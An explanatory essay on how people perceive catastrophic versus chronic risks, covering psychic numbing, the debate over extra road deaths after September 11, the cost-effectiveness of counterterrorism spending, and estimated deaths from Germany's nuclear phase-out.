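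The evidence that fear levels off is stronger than the evidence that social circles explain it. Some of the experiments were very small. One divided only 30 people among the three death tolls, and its results are compatible with fear rising by another two points between 100 and 1,000 deaths. But an experiment with 138 students also found no increase, with a much smaller margin of error. The size of a person's own social circle correlated only weakly (0.11) with the number of deaths that person found most frightening. Galesic and Garcia-Retamero suggest that people go by a general sense of how large such circles are. People may also just treat 100 as a convenient round number for "a great many".

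In the last experiment, German students were more afraid of a disease killing people in Germany than of one killing people in Egypt, and the number of victims affected their fear only when the victims were in Germany. If these results hold outside the laboratory, fear will help people distinguish a serious local disaster from a minor one, but it will be of little use for comparing a disaster that kills a thousand people with one that kills a million.

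Psychic numbing is a loss of sensitivity to additional lives as the number at stake grows. In *Valuing life*, Slovic (2024) compares it to a whisper that is audible in a quiet room but not in a noisy one. In an experiment he describes, people said how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. When a disease threatened 15,000 people, the median answer was 9,000 lives. When it threatened 290,000, the median was 100,000. Participants were in effect willing to pay about $1,111 per life saved in the smaller group and $100 in the larger one.

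If distress grew with the square root of the number of deaths in an event, a disaster that killed 3,000 people would feel about 55 times as bad as a single death. Hazards A and B both kill 3,000 people per century on average, but B kills them in a single disaster, so people who reacted to each of A's deaths individually would find A far worse. Numbing alone would therefore make people more willing to accept catastrophes, the opposite of what many accounts of dread would suggest.

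Experiments on numbing have had mixed results. The grant experiment was one of several that Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues reported in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997). In *Numbing or sensitization?* (2021), Ziano, Xiao and colleagues repeated two of the others, with 4,799 participants in total. Both asked people to compare saving a given number of lives, such as 4,500, in a small population and in a large one. Two attempts to repeat one experiment found numbing again. In three attempts to repeat the other, participants preferred to save people from the larger population, which is the opposite of numbing. Numbing thus seems to depend on how researchers ask the question.

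Slovic also makes a stronger claim, that "the more who die, the less we care". He cites an Israeli study by Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov in which people gave more towards treating one sick child than towards treating a group of eight, although treatment cost $300,000 in both cases. This claim needs caution because a 2024 attempt to repeat another experiment by Kogut and Ritov found that people were no more willing to give to a single identified victim than to a single unidentified one. FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists the attempt.

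Slovic's examples from outside the laboratory are disturbing but hard to interpret. In one, the expected death toll of the American plan for nuclear war rose from about 15 million in 1955 to more than 200 million in 1961. According to the former nuclear strategist Daniel Ellsberg, the toll rose because hydrogen bombs had become available, not because anyone had judged the additional deaths necessary. Numbing may have made the increase easier to accept, but so may military routine or the belief that nobody would ever carry out the plan.

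### Learning from years without a disaster

People learn about some dangers from descriptions, such as a leaflet listing a drug's side effects, and about others from their own experience, such as crossing a busy street. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) found in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* that the two kinds of learning can lead to very different choices. People who read the probabilities tend to give rare events too much weight, while people who learn by trying the options tend to give them too little.

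In later experiments with repeated choices, people choose between losing 1 point for certain and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20, which have the same expected loss. At first they tend to prefer the certain loss, but after fewer than five rounds of seeing the results, they switch to the gamble.

Small samples are an obvious reason why people who learn from experience underweight rare events. Someone who takes the gamble ten times has a 60% chance of never losing, and so may conclude that it is safe. Some critics have argued that this accounts for the whole effect, but Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people underweight rare events by more than their limited samples would explain. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, refer to a dozen years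 of research that has found systematic differences between learning from description and learning from experience.

Few American homeowners bought flood insurance, even though the government heavily subsidised it. Slovic and colleagues report that people in laboratory experiments preferred to insure against small, fairly likely losses and tended to refuse insurance against large, unlikely ones. Economists had assumed the reverse, because insurance is most valuable when it protects against ruin. Homeowners were not counting on a government rescue, since most expected no federal aid. Many seemed to think of insurance as an investment, and a policy that never pays out looks like a poor one. The researchers also suggest that people have a limited capacity for concern and could not live normally if they worried about every improbable danger.

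A flood with a 1 in 100 chance each year has a 22% chance of happening at least once in 25 years, and people in the laboratory found insurance more attractive when they considered the longer period. This suggests that some of the neglect of flood risk comes from how people think about small probabilities, not from a settled willingness to take the risk.

### Catastrophes that have never happened

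The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2016) argues in *The tragedy of the uncommons* that societies are especially likely to neglect and mismanage catastrophes they have never experienced. The title plays on "the tragedy of the commons", in which people ruin a shared resource, such as a fishery, because each gains by taking more. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's summary of a lecture by Wiener, also titled *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, societies can overcome the older problem by learning from experience and organising a response. A catastrophe that occurs only once, or ends the society it strikes, allows no such learning. Wiener considers this inability to learn a better argument for acting in advance than uncertainty about the probabilities.

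Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in a 2008 book chapter about global risks that availability makes people underestimate the likelihood of a catastrophe that threatens all of humanity, because nobody alive remembers one. He noted that people who have lived through small floods tend to treat the worst of them as the upper limit instead of as a warning that a larger one is possible. He also argued that human emotions do not grow in proportion to the number of lives at stake, which is close to Slovic's account of numbing.

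Wiener's theory predicts that the public will worry more than experts about familiar, vivid dangers, but less than experts about rare and unprecedented ones. The German survey of attitudes to AI does not fit this prediction, since the public thought it more likely than the experts did that AI would destroy humanity. This may be only weak evidence against the theory, because the survey described the danger to its participants, and people tend to overweight rare events that they learn about from descriptions. The survey does not show whether people think about AI destroying humanity when nobody is asking.

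A society that hasn't prepared for a catastrophe hasn't necessarily neglected it. Some catastrophes have never happened because they are practically impossible, and ignoring them is not a mistake. Wiener warns that precautions against one catastrophe can take resources from more important problems or increase the risk of another.

### Why chronic harms fade from view

People can overlook chronic harms despite having plenty of experience of them, partly through habituation, the weakening of a reaction as its cause is repeated. The "common" end of the common–dread scale is for hazards that people have got used to. Kasperson and colleagues list several well-documented hazards that aroused little public interest in the 1980s: smoking, driving without a seat belt, radon gas in houses, and cancer-causing moulds in peanut butter. Habituation might explain indifference to the first two, but it cannot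 explain indifference to radon, because people do not get used to a gas they have never noticed.

Treating a small probability as zero can lead people to neglect chronic hazards as well as catastrophes, because the risk from each exposure may seem too small to justify a precaution. In the early 1980s, fewer than 20% of American motorists wore seat belts. The chance of dying on a single car trip was about 1 in 3.5 million, and a driver could make thousands of trips without an accident and take this as proof of skill. Over 50 years and about 40,000 trips, however, the chance of death came to 1% and the chance of at least one disabling injury to 33%. As with floods, people in experiments were more willing to protect themselves when they considered the lifetime figures.

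Other chronic harms are hard to see because nobody can tell which cases they caused. The earlier calculations assumed that Hazard A's 30 deaths a year were easy to count. Suppose instead that A is a pollutant, and that its victims die of a disease that kills 1,000 people a year anyway. Doctors cannot tell which deaths the pollutant caused, so the victims' families don't know either. The 30 deaths also don't stand out in the annual total, which would vary by about 32 (the square root of 1,000) through chance alone. Researchers could detect the extra deaths by collecting many years of records or by comparing exposed and unexposed populations.

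Chronic harm also lacks a single event for journalists to report. Kasperson and colleagues start their account of amplification with a "risk event", which usually has a particular time and place, as an accident does. A steady toll of scattered deaths becomes news only when somebody publishes a finding about it or discovers a source of pollution. Even then, attention may settle on only part of the problem. In 1984 the American Environmental Protection Agency concentrated on traces of the pesticide ethylene dibromide in food and groundwater, and the public heard about those. The agency knew that leaded petrol was also a significant source of exposure, because it released the chemical into the air.

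One common explanation for the neglect of chronic harms, that their victims are only statistics, now looks weak. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, discuss the widespread belief that people will spend more to save a known individual than an unknown one. But a 2024 replication of a well-known experiment on charitable giving, listed in FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, found no such effect.

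### Before and after a disaster

Whether people overweight a catastrophe can depend on how recently one has occurred. Imagine a town threatened by Hazard B, which will most likely go decades without a disaster. During that time, residents have no disaster to remember, reporters have none to cover, and anyone who pays for protection sees no return. Most of the processes described above would lead the town to do too little. If the disaster then strikes, residents can recall it easily, the news media cover it repeatedly, and officials come under pressure to act. The town may now do too much, although the chance of another disaster is still 1 in 100 a year. The usual example of such a reaction is many Americans' avoidance of flying after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

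This would explain how people can dread a dam failure and still live calmly below a dam. They think about the disaster when answering a questionnaire, but their daily experience gives them no reason to. A high dread rating therefore predicts how strongly people will react after a disaster better than it predicts how well they have prepared for one.

The evidence for this pattern comes from separate experiments and surveys, none of which followed a population from before a disaster to after it. There are also exceptions. Opponents of nuclear power worried about a major accident before one had happened, partly because they had heard it described so often. But if the pattern is broadly right, a government cannot correct for dread by always giving catastrophes less weight, because this would worsen the neglect in the decades before a disaster, even if it might be sensible in the year after one.

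## Terrorism and road deaths

Hijackers killed about 3,000 people in the United States on September 11, 2001, including 256 on the four airliners they seized. Americans flew much less than usual over the following months. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer proposed that some people drove instead, and that the extra driving led to further deaths in road crashes, which hardly anyone noticed. This would be a case of risk substitution, in which people avoid one hazard by accepting another.

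Gigerenzer's "dread hypothesis" is a chain of four steps:

1. The attacks made people afraid of flying.
2. They flew less.
3. Some of them drove instead.
4. The extra driving led to more deaths on the roads.

The claim that fear of terrorism leads people to fly less and drive more needs evidence for each step. People may fly less because airports have become slower, and someone who cancels a flight may stay at home instead of driving.

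Driving is so much more dangerous than flying that even a small shift from planes to cars could matter. Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, cites an estimate that driving 12 miles carries about the same risk of death as a nonstop flight. By that estimate, replacing a nonstop flight with a 600-mile drive makes the risk about 50 times as high.

### Estimates of the extra deaths

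Gigerenzer first tested the hypothesis in *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), using data from the last three months of 2001. He found 353 more road deaths than the average for the same months of 1996 to 2000, according to Science News' *9/11's Fatal Road Toll*.

His 2006 paper covers the full year from October 2001 to September 2002. Fatal crashes were already about nine a month above the five-year average before the attacks, so he added nine to each month's average. Over the year, fatal crashes exceeded this baseline by 1,505. At 1.06 deaths per fatal crash, that is 1,595 deaths, about six times the number killed on the planes.

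Other researchers used different baselines and got very different results. Michael Sivak and Michael Flannagan projected deaths from the trend over the first eight months of 2000 and 2001, and found 1,018 more deaths than expected in three months (University of Michigan, *Roadway deaths up after 9/11 due largely to local driving*, 2004). But *Driving under the influence (of stress)* (Su, Tran and colleagues, 2009) found no statistically significant national increase in deaths or miles driven.

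| Study | Period | Baseline | Extra road deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gigerenzer (2004) | Oct–Dec 2001 | Average of the same months, 1996–2000 | 353 |
| Gigerenzer (2006) | Oct 2001–Sept 2002 | The same average plus nine crashes a month | 1,595 |
| University of Michigan | Oct–Dec 2001 | Trend from January–August of 2000 and 2001 | 1,018 |
| Su and colleagues | Oct–Dec 2001 | The same months of 1999 and 2000 | No significant increase |

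Fatal crashes exceeded the five-year average in all 12 months after the attacks. If the months were independent and each was equally likely to fall above or below the average, this would happen by chance once in 4,096 times. But the months are not independent, because a change in the weather or the economy can affect several in a row.

The timing of the deaths fits the hypothesis less well. Air travel was down 20% in October 2001 but only 12% in December, so people were already returning to flying. Yet the surplus of fatal crashes grew from about 106 a month in late 2001 to 132 a month over the next nine months. If people who avoided flying accounted for most of these crashes, the surplus should have shrunk.

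### Did Americans drive more?

In the first eight months of 2001, Americans drove 0.9% more than in the same months of 2000. The year-on-year increase rose to 2.8% for October to December, stayed near 3% until September 2002, and fell to 0.5% in the following six months. Gigerenzer treated 0.9% as the normal increase and attributed the excess to the September 11 attacks.

Su and colleagues objected that 0.9% growth in driving was unusually low. *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019) recounts in its review of the dispute that American driving grew by an average of 2.91% a year between 1970 and 2004. By that standard, driving in late 2001 was normal, and there was no extra driving to explain any deaths.

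Rural interstate highways provide better evidence, because they carry much of the country's long-distance traffic. Traffic on them had been growing by 1%, about as fast as on other roads. Growth jumped to 5.2% in the three months after the attacks, then slowed to 3.7% and 2.2%, and traffic fell slightly after a year. A long-term national average cannot explain a jump concentrated on the roads people would use instead of flying.

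Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied to Su and colleagues in 2012 with figures for the 50 states and Washington, D.C. In the last three months of 2001, monthly driving per person was 27.2 miles higher than a year earlier, compared with an average increase of 9.9 miles for those months over the previous five years. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer also pointed out that Su's team had tested for a national change with nine monthly totals, which gave the test a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in their data. The lack of a statistically significant result is therefore weak evidence that driving did not change.

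Driving increased most in states with many miles of major highway per inhabitant. Nearness to New York, where surveys had found the most stress, mattered less. This fits the idea that frightened people drive more only if they have the roads and cars to do so. Deaths also rose more in states where driving rose more, with a correlation of 0.42. But the correlation between extra deaths and highway length was only 0.19, too low to distinguish from zero. The state figures therefore support the link between highways and driving better than the idea that highways led to more deaths by increasing driving.

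### Who died, and why?

*Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents: An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?*, a letter replying to Gigerenzer, objected that even if flying fell while driving and road deaths rose, the people who avoided flying were not necessarily the ones who died. The ecological fallacy is the error of drawing conclusions about individuals from totals for groups. Someone killed in a crash two miles from home may never have planned to fly. The state figures have the same problem because they are also totals.

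Sivak and Flannagan's results show that the objection is serious. Local roads accounted for 45% of the extra deaths they found. Travel on rural interstates was 4% higher than they expected, but deaths there were only 1% higher. Pedestrians and cyclists also made up a disproportionate share of the increase. Sivak considered this evidence against a simple shift from planes to interstates. He and Flannagan suggested that families had taken more leisure trips by car, and that many business trips people would have made by air did not take place.

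Some evidence supports the other side. Ayton and colleagues mention a 2004 analysis by the psychologist Jonathan Baron, who found that fatal crashes involving out-of-state drivers rose more than those involving local drivers. People driving far from home are more likely to be on a trip they might otherwise have made by plane.

Extra driving also seems to explain only part of the increase. If 0.9% was the normal growth rate, Americans drove about 1.9% more than expected in the last three months of 2001. There are usually about 9,000 fatal crashes in three months, so at average risk the extra driving would cause about 170 more, but Gigerenzer counted a surplus of 317.

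Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon of Cornell University found a similar split using another method. The Cornell Daily Sun (2005) reported that an early version of their study used records of fatal crashes from 1994 to 2003. In the version published in 2009, they controlled for weather, road conditions and time trends, and attributed 327 deaths a month in late 2001 to travellers' response to the attacks. The effect faded over time, and they estimated a total of up to 2,300 deaths. They calculated that the increase in miles driven accounted for only 185 of the 327 monthly deaths.

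Stress may explain some of the remainder. Su and colleagues found a significant increase in road deaths in the Northeast, the region closest to the attacks on New York, without a matching increase in driving. Fatal crashes in which police cited someone for alcohol or drugs also rose there. If stress made people drive worse, the attacks still caused these deaths, but not by leading people to drive instead of fly, so telling people that flying is safer would not have prevented them.

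### Fear or inconvenience

People had reasons other than fear to avoid airports. Airlines told passengers to arrive up to two hours early, and security staff searched more of them. Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2007), in *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures*, measured how much the new screening of all checked baggage deterred passengers. Airports introduced the screening at different times, so the researchers could compare airports that had it with those that did not yet.

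Screening reduced the number of passengers starting a journey by about 6%, and by about 9% at the 50 busiest airports. Driving is easiest on short trips, and for trips of less than 500 miles from those airports the reduction was about 16%. Passengers changing planes did not have to go through screening again, and their numbers did not fall. Fear should have affected both groups, so it is unlikely to explain the reduction.

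Blalock and colleagues estimated that the resulting switch to driving killed about 129 people in the last quarter of 2002. They multiplied 3.2 million lost trips by 2.7 boardings per trip and by 15 road deaths per million lost boardings. The estimate looks high, because at 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles driven, roughly the American rate at the time, 129 deaths would require about 2,700 extra miles of driving for every lost trip. The median round trip in their data was about 2,400 miles, and some of the people who gave up flying must have stayed at home or shared a car.

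The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Excess Automobile Deaths as a Result of 9/11* (2013), quotes an essay that gives a larger figure, attributing 500 or more extra road deaths a year to airport delays. Multiplying 129 by four gives about the same number, but this assumes that the effect continued at full strength. Blalock and colleagues could not measure the effect beyond early 2003 and expected passengers to return as airports improved their equipment.

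Airports began introducing this procedure in 2002, so it cannot explain the extra deaths in late 2001. Other delays might explain some of them. Rossiter and Dresner (2004), in *The impact of the September 11th security fee and passenger wait time*, concluded that a new ticket fee and longer waits both led travellers to drive instead of fly, and that the waits probably mattered more. Nobody has separated the effect of fear from that of inconvenience in the months just after the attacks.

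### Madrid and London

Two later attacks allow a partial test of whether the same thing happens elsewhere. On March 11, 2004, bombs on four commuter trains in Madrid killed 191 people. *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk* (López-Rousseau, 2005) found that Spaniards took fewer trains for about two months, but that they did not drive more and road deaths fell.

Spain had fewer cars per person than the United States and better public transport. Its people had also lived through decades of terrorism, which may have made one more attack less frightening. One case is not enough to tell which difference mattered. Still, the Spanish figures show that avoiding a feared form of transport does not always lead to more road deaths.

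On July 7, 2005, bombs killed 52 people on three underground trains and a bus in London. Ayton and colleagues compared the months after the attacks with predictions based on other years, and found signs that some people had switched from the Underground to bicycles, rather than to cars. Underground journeys were 7.1% below the prediction and bicycle journeys were 10.6% above it. In the second half of the year, 214 more cyclists were killed or injured than predicted, an increase of 15.4%. Most were injured rather than killed. Per trip, cycling in London was about 16 times as deadly as taking the Underground.

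Very few of the passengers who left the Underground can have taken up cycling. About 1.1 million people travelled into central London by Underground each day, and 18,000 by bicycle. A 7.1% fall in Underground passengers is about 78,000 people, while a 10.6% rise in cyclists is about 1,900. Even if every new cyclist had come from the Underground, roughly 39 out of 40 of the passengers who left it would have done something else.

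### What survives of the dread hypothesis

Americans flew less after September 11, and they probably drove more on long-distance routes. More people probably died on the roads than otherwise would have, perhaps several hundred in the first three months. The common claim that 1,500 people died because they were afraid to fly goes beyond the evidence. It attributes every death above the baseline to fear, but perhaps half of the increase came from something other than extra driving, and people avoided flying because of inconvenience as well as fear.

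Whether those who did switch out of fear made a mistake depends on what they could have known. Ayton and colleagues point out that the attacks might have been the first of many. A man tried to blow up an American airliner 14 weeks after September 11, and two weeks after the July attacks in London, bombers tried again there with four bombs but killed no one. Still, a 600-mile drive would have been safer than flying only if flying had become about 50 times more dangerous. That was hard to rule out in the first week, but it became less credible with each month without another hijacking.

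### Terrorism deaths and road deaths

Governments face a similar choice when they divide money between preventing attacks and preventing accidents. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimates that 36,640 people died on US roads in 2025, down from 39,254 the year before. *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, also from NHTSA, estimates 16,750 deaths for the first half of 2026.

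There is no equally current official count of terrorism deaths. In July 2026, the Senate's homeland security committee complained in *Failure to Protect* that the administration had not produced a legally required report on domestic terrorism. Private and academic counts differ because they define terrorism differently. *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, counts 50 people killed in 2025 and includes violence motivated by personal grievances. A University of Maryland database, described in HSToday's *Report Tracks Nearly 3,000 Terrorism and Targeted Violence Incidents Across U.S.*, records 491 deaths from 2023 to 2025, but it also covers attacks in schools and workplaces.

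Even the broadest of these counts is tiny compared with the road toll, which was about 117,000 over the same three years. *Politically Motivated Killers*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has the longest series. It counts 3,577 people murdered by terrorists on American soil between 1975 and 2025, or about 70 a year. In 2025, road crashes killed 3,577 people every 36 days. The drop in road deaths between 2024 and 2025 was 37 times the average annual toll from terrorism.

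These figures do not show that the government spends too much on counterterrorism. A hazard that kills more people can also be more expensive to reduce, so spending should be judged by how much harm the next million dollars would avert in each case.

### How many attacks must security prevent?

The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart have approached this question by asking how many attacks a security measure would have to prevent to pay for itself. The advantage of this break-even test is that nobody needs to know the probability of an attack in advance. One works out the number of attacks that would justify the spending, then asks whether it is believable:

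attacks needed per year = annual cost ÷ (loss per attack × share of attacks stopped)

"Attacks needed" means attacks that would have succeeded if the measure did not exist.

Baggage screening, for example, cost $1.5 billion in 2003, according to Blalock and colleagues. American regulators have typically been willing to spend between $1 million and $10 million to save a life, so if a bomb in a suitcase killed 200 people, the deaths alone would represent a loss of $200 million to $2 billion. A bombing might also frighten passengers away. Airlines estimated that the September 11 attacks cost them about $10.1 billion in revenue in the last quarter of 2001, and the last row of the table assumes that one bombing would cost them the same amount.

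| Loss counted per bombing | Attacks needed if screening stops all of them | Attacks needed if it stops half |
|---|---|---|
| 200 deaths at $1 million each | 7.5 a year | 15 a year |
| 200 deaths at $10 million each | 3 every 4 years | 3 every 2 years |
| The same deaths at $10 million, plus $10.1 billion in lost revenue | 1 every 8 years | 1 every 4 years |

The answer depends heavily on what counts as a loss. It seems reasonable to hope to prevent one bombing every eight years, but not 15 a year. But the lost revenue overstates the cost to society, because people who don't buy plane tickets spend some of the money elsewhere. Public alarm also causes much of the lost revenue. If a government could calm the public after an attack, as Gigerenzer recommends, each attack would do less damage and preventing it would be worth less.

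Screening also has costs outside its budget. If it really caused 129 road deaths every quarter, valuing them at $10 million each would add about $5.2 billion a year to its cost. Screening would then have to prevent more than three bombings a year, counting only the deaths on board. Waiting time is another cost. Before September 11, the Cato Institute's *The Cost of Antiterrorist Rhetoric* calculated that making every passenger arrive half an hour earlier used about $9 billion worth of time a year. That is as large as the loss from four or five such bombings.

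In 2008, Stewart and Mueller applied a related method to the increase in American homeland security spending after 2001. They estimated that it cost between $64 million and $600 million per life saved, as Ayton and colleagues report. To justify its cost, the spending would have had to save more than six times as many people as they estimated, even using the lowest cost and the highest value of a life.

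The test counts 200 deaths in one plane as no worse than 200 separate deaths. Officials who consider the single disaster twice as bad would require only half as many prevented attacks as the first two rows of the table show. A measure that fails the test may therefore reflect a value judgment rather than, or in addition to, a mistake about the danger. Some officials may also hope to reassure the public, but there is little sign that reassurance brought people back to airports. Passenger numbers did not rise when federal employees took over screening in 2002, although 59% of respondents in a 2004 poll felt safer with federal screeners than with private ones.

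### Why past deaths may mislead

Defenders of security spending can reply that terrorists, unlike icy roads, respond to precautions. If airports stopped screening bags, more people might try to put bombs in them, so the number of attempts now is a poor guide to the number there would be without screening. But attackers who adapt can also get around a precaution. The man who tried to blow up an airliner in December 2001 had hidden the explosive in his shoe, and screeners then began asking passengers to remove their shoes. If a would-be bomber who cannot attack a plane attacks a train instead, airport security has protected the plane without saving any lives overall. Adaptation therefore makes the benefit of each measure more uncertain, since it could be larger or smaller than it appears.

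A related reply is that few people may die from terrorism because governments spend so much to stop it, in which case the low death toll is a reason to keep spending. Some prevented attacks are known. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted 35 disrupted plots and 39 attacks in 2025. If the plots had killed as many people on average as the attacks did, they would have added about 45 deaths. To match the year's road deaths, they would have had to kill more than 1,000 people each.

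Disrupted plots do not include the attacks that people never planned because they expected to fail. Nobody can count those directly, but the period before the increase in spending gives some idea. About 3,000 of the 3,577 deaths in the Cato count occurred on September 11. Even if all the others had occurred earlier, terrorists would have killed only about 22 people a year between 1975 and the attacks. Ordinary terrorism was therefore rare in the United States before the new measures, so they cannot be the main reason it is rare now. They may, however, have prevented another attack on the scale of September 11.

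The deaths that safety measures prevent go uncounted, which is an argument for spending on road safety as well as counterterrorism. Without seat belts, speed limits and traffic police, many more than 36,640 people would presumably have died on American roads in 2025. Taken alone, this argument would justify any amount of spending on any hazard that has become rare. Officials can test whether a measure works by introducing it in some places before others, as happened by accident with baggage screening, or by checking how often undercover inspectors get a fake bomb through security.

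Past deaths do not limit how bad a future attack could be, and this is the most serious objection to relying on them. An analyst in 2000 who averaged the previous 25 years would have found at most a couple of dozen deaths a year. The next year, 3,000 people died in one morning. A later attack could be larger still, and the rare extreme events matter more than all the rest. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a nuclear or biological attack that kills a million people. That is an expected 1,000 deaths a year, 14 times the average in the Cato count but still a small fraction of the number killed on the roads.

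If that probability is roughly right, preventing such an attack deserves far more money than past attacks alone would justify. But this argument supports guarding nuclear material and watching for dangerous pathogens much more than searching suitcases. It also depends entirely on the figure of 1 in 1,000, which no count of past attacks can confirm.

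## Nuclear power and coal pollution

Nuclear reactors and coal plants both generate electricity, so they allow a more direct comparison between a dreaded hazard and a chronic one than terrorism and road crashes do. Researchers can divide the deaths from each source by the terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity it generates. For scale, Germany uses 500 to 600 TWh a year. Nuclear power has scored high on dread since psychologists began measuring it, but it has killed far fewer people per TWh than coal.

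### Deaths per unit of electricity

Coal plants give off sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and fine particles, which make fatal heart and lung disease more common among people who breathe them. Researchers cannot count these deaths individually, so they estimate them from how much pollution a plant emits, how much this adds to the air where people live, and how much that raises the death rate. The last figure comes from studies that follow large populations. In ESCAPE, a European project covering more than 350,000 people, the death rate was 7% higher for every additional 5 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre of air.

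In *The Unintended Consequences*, Winters gives estimates for German power stations in the years after 2011, taken from a draft study of the country's nuclear closures. The last column is the deaths divided by the output.

| Fuel | Output (TWh a year) | Estimated deaths a year | Deaths per TWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard coal | 118.3 | 3,776 | 32 |
| Lignite (brown coal) | 160.4 | 4,143 | 26 |
| Natural gas | 39.8 | 366 | 9 |

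These rates could easily be wrong by a factor of two. When the researchers instead used air monitors near the plants to estimate the extra deaths from the closures, they got about half as many. But that method left out the more than 90% of the population who lived over 20 kilometres from a plant, so it probably missed many deaths.

After a reactor accident, investigators can count the workers who die of radiation sickness within weeks, but later cancers make up most of the estimated death toll. Researchers estimate these cancer deaths by multiplying people's radiation doses by a risk per unit of dose, and they disagree about whether very small doses do any harm. If such doses are harmful, a tiny risk to each of hundreds of millions of people can add up to thousands of deaths.

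Estimates of deaths from the 1986 accident at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, vary widely for this reason. Some are several times higher than 4,000, although *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (Núñez-Mujica, Pineda and colleagues, 2026), a report for two pro-nuclear groups, implies that even the most pessimistic are around that number.

Nuclear power would be less deadly than coal even if its death toll were much higher. Without the closures, Germany's reactors would have produced about 139 TWh a year. To match hard coal's 32 deaths per TWh, they would have had to cause about 4,450 deaths a year, more than the toll of one Chernobyl if that accident killed 4,000 people. Even if Chernobyl killed 40,000 people and coal is only half as deadly as estimated, Germany alone would have to have an accident on that scale every 18 years for its reactors to be as deadly as coal.

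The National Research Council calculated in a 2010 study that replacing the United States' 104 reactors with coal plants in 2005 would have caused thousands of additional early deaths a year, according to Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power*.

### Germany after Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Four days later, the German government ordered eight of the country's 17 reactors offline. An estimated 250,000 people joined anti-nuclear protests in the weeks after the accident, and by the end of May the government had decided to close every reactor by 2022.

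According to Clean Energy Wire, Social Democrats and Greens had already agreed on that deadline with the utilities after taking office in 1998. In 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of seven reactors by eight years and of the other ten by 14 years. It cancelled the extensions after Fukushima.

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated what the closures cost. To do this, they had to work out how much each remaining power station would have run if the closed reactors had stayed open. Comparing pollution before and after 2011 would not have isolated the effect of the closures, because fuel prices had changed and Germany had more than doubled its renewable capacity.

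To find out, the researchers trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict each plant's output from electricity demand, the weather, fuel costs and the availability of other plants. They used about 4.5 million hourly records from 2015 to 2017 and treated each connection to a neighbouring country as another plant, so that the model also covered imports.

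They then repeated the predictions as if the closed reactors were still running. They assumed that these would have run at 80% of capacity on average and subtracted that output from the demand other plants had to meet. The difference between the two sets of predictions is the estimated effect of the closures. On data not used to train it, the model explained 61% of the variation in plants' hourly output and 93% of the variation in their annual averages.

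By this method, the closures removed 53.2 TWh of nuclear electricity a year. Coal replaced about 65% of it, imports 19% and gas 16%. In the draft, Jarvis and colleagues estimated that the resulting air pollution caused more than 1,100 deaths a year, about 80% of them from hard coal. They valued each death at $7.9 million and each tonne of carbon dioxide at $50.

| Effect of the closures | Cost ($ billion a year) |
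|---|---|
| Deaths from air pollution | 8.7 |
| Illness from air pollution | 0.2 |
| Climate damage from 36 million extra tonnes of carbon dioxide | 1.8 |
| More expensive generation and imports | 1.6 |
| Lower accident risk and less nuclear waste | −0.2 |
| Total | about 12 |

The draft's estimate of the electricity lost to the reactor closures is probably too high. Two of the eight reactors that the government shut in 2011 were already idle, one since 2007 and the other since 2009. The draft's estimate of output without the closures, 139 TWh a year, is therefore higher than the 133 TWh that German reactors produced in 2010. Using the 2010 figure would reduce the estimated loss by about an eighth, which is not enough to change the overall result.

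### Why the estimates vary

Jarvis and colleagues estimated the cost at €3 to €8 billion a year in the version they published in 2022. The whole range is below the draft's estimate of $12 billion, which was worth nearly €11 billion at 2017 exchange rates. Deschenes (2022) explains in *Out of phase* that the final analysis used data up to 2019, and that coal still replaced much of the nuclear output when the analysis allowed for faster investment in renewables.

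In the draft's own checks, changing such assumptions lowers the estimated cost of the phase-out. The annual cost is $1.8 billion lower if the phase-out led Germany to build more wind and solar power than it otherwise would have. Valuing a life at $3 million, as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development does for Germany, reduces the cost of the deaths from $8.7 billion to $3.3 billion, though the number of deaths stays the same.

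A lower cost therefore does not necessarily mean fewer deaths. If deaths make up 70% of the published cost range, as they did in the draft, that range corresponds to roughly 300 to 800 deaths a year when each life is valued at $7.9 million, but 800 to 2,100 when it is valued at $3 million. The figure of 1,100 deaths comes from the draft, while the published headline estimate is in euros.

More recent estimates differ even more. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* (Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues, 2025) attributes 5,800 deaths and 230 million tonnes of greenhouse gases to the closures since 2011. The 2026 report for the pro-nuclear groups, which shares two authors with that study, gives 24,000 deaths and 950 million tonnes up to March 2026. Both work out at about 25 deaths per million tonnes, so they differ over how much coal the reactors would have replaced rather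 than how deadly coal is.

The higher estimate rests on generous assumptions. Núñez-Mujica and colleagues compare nuclear output in every year with the 2010 level, as if no reactor would have closed by 2026. They also assume that coal replaced 98% of the lost output until 2023, whereas Jarvis and colleagues found 65%. The toll is more likely to be in the thousands than the tens of thousands.

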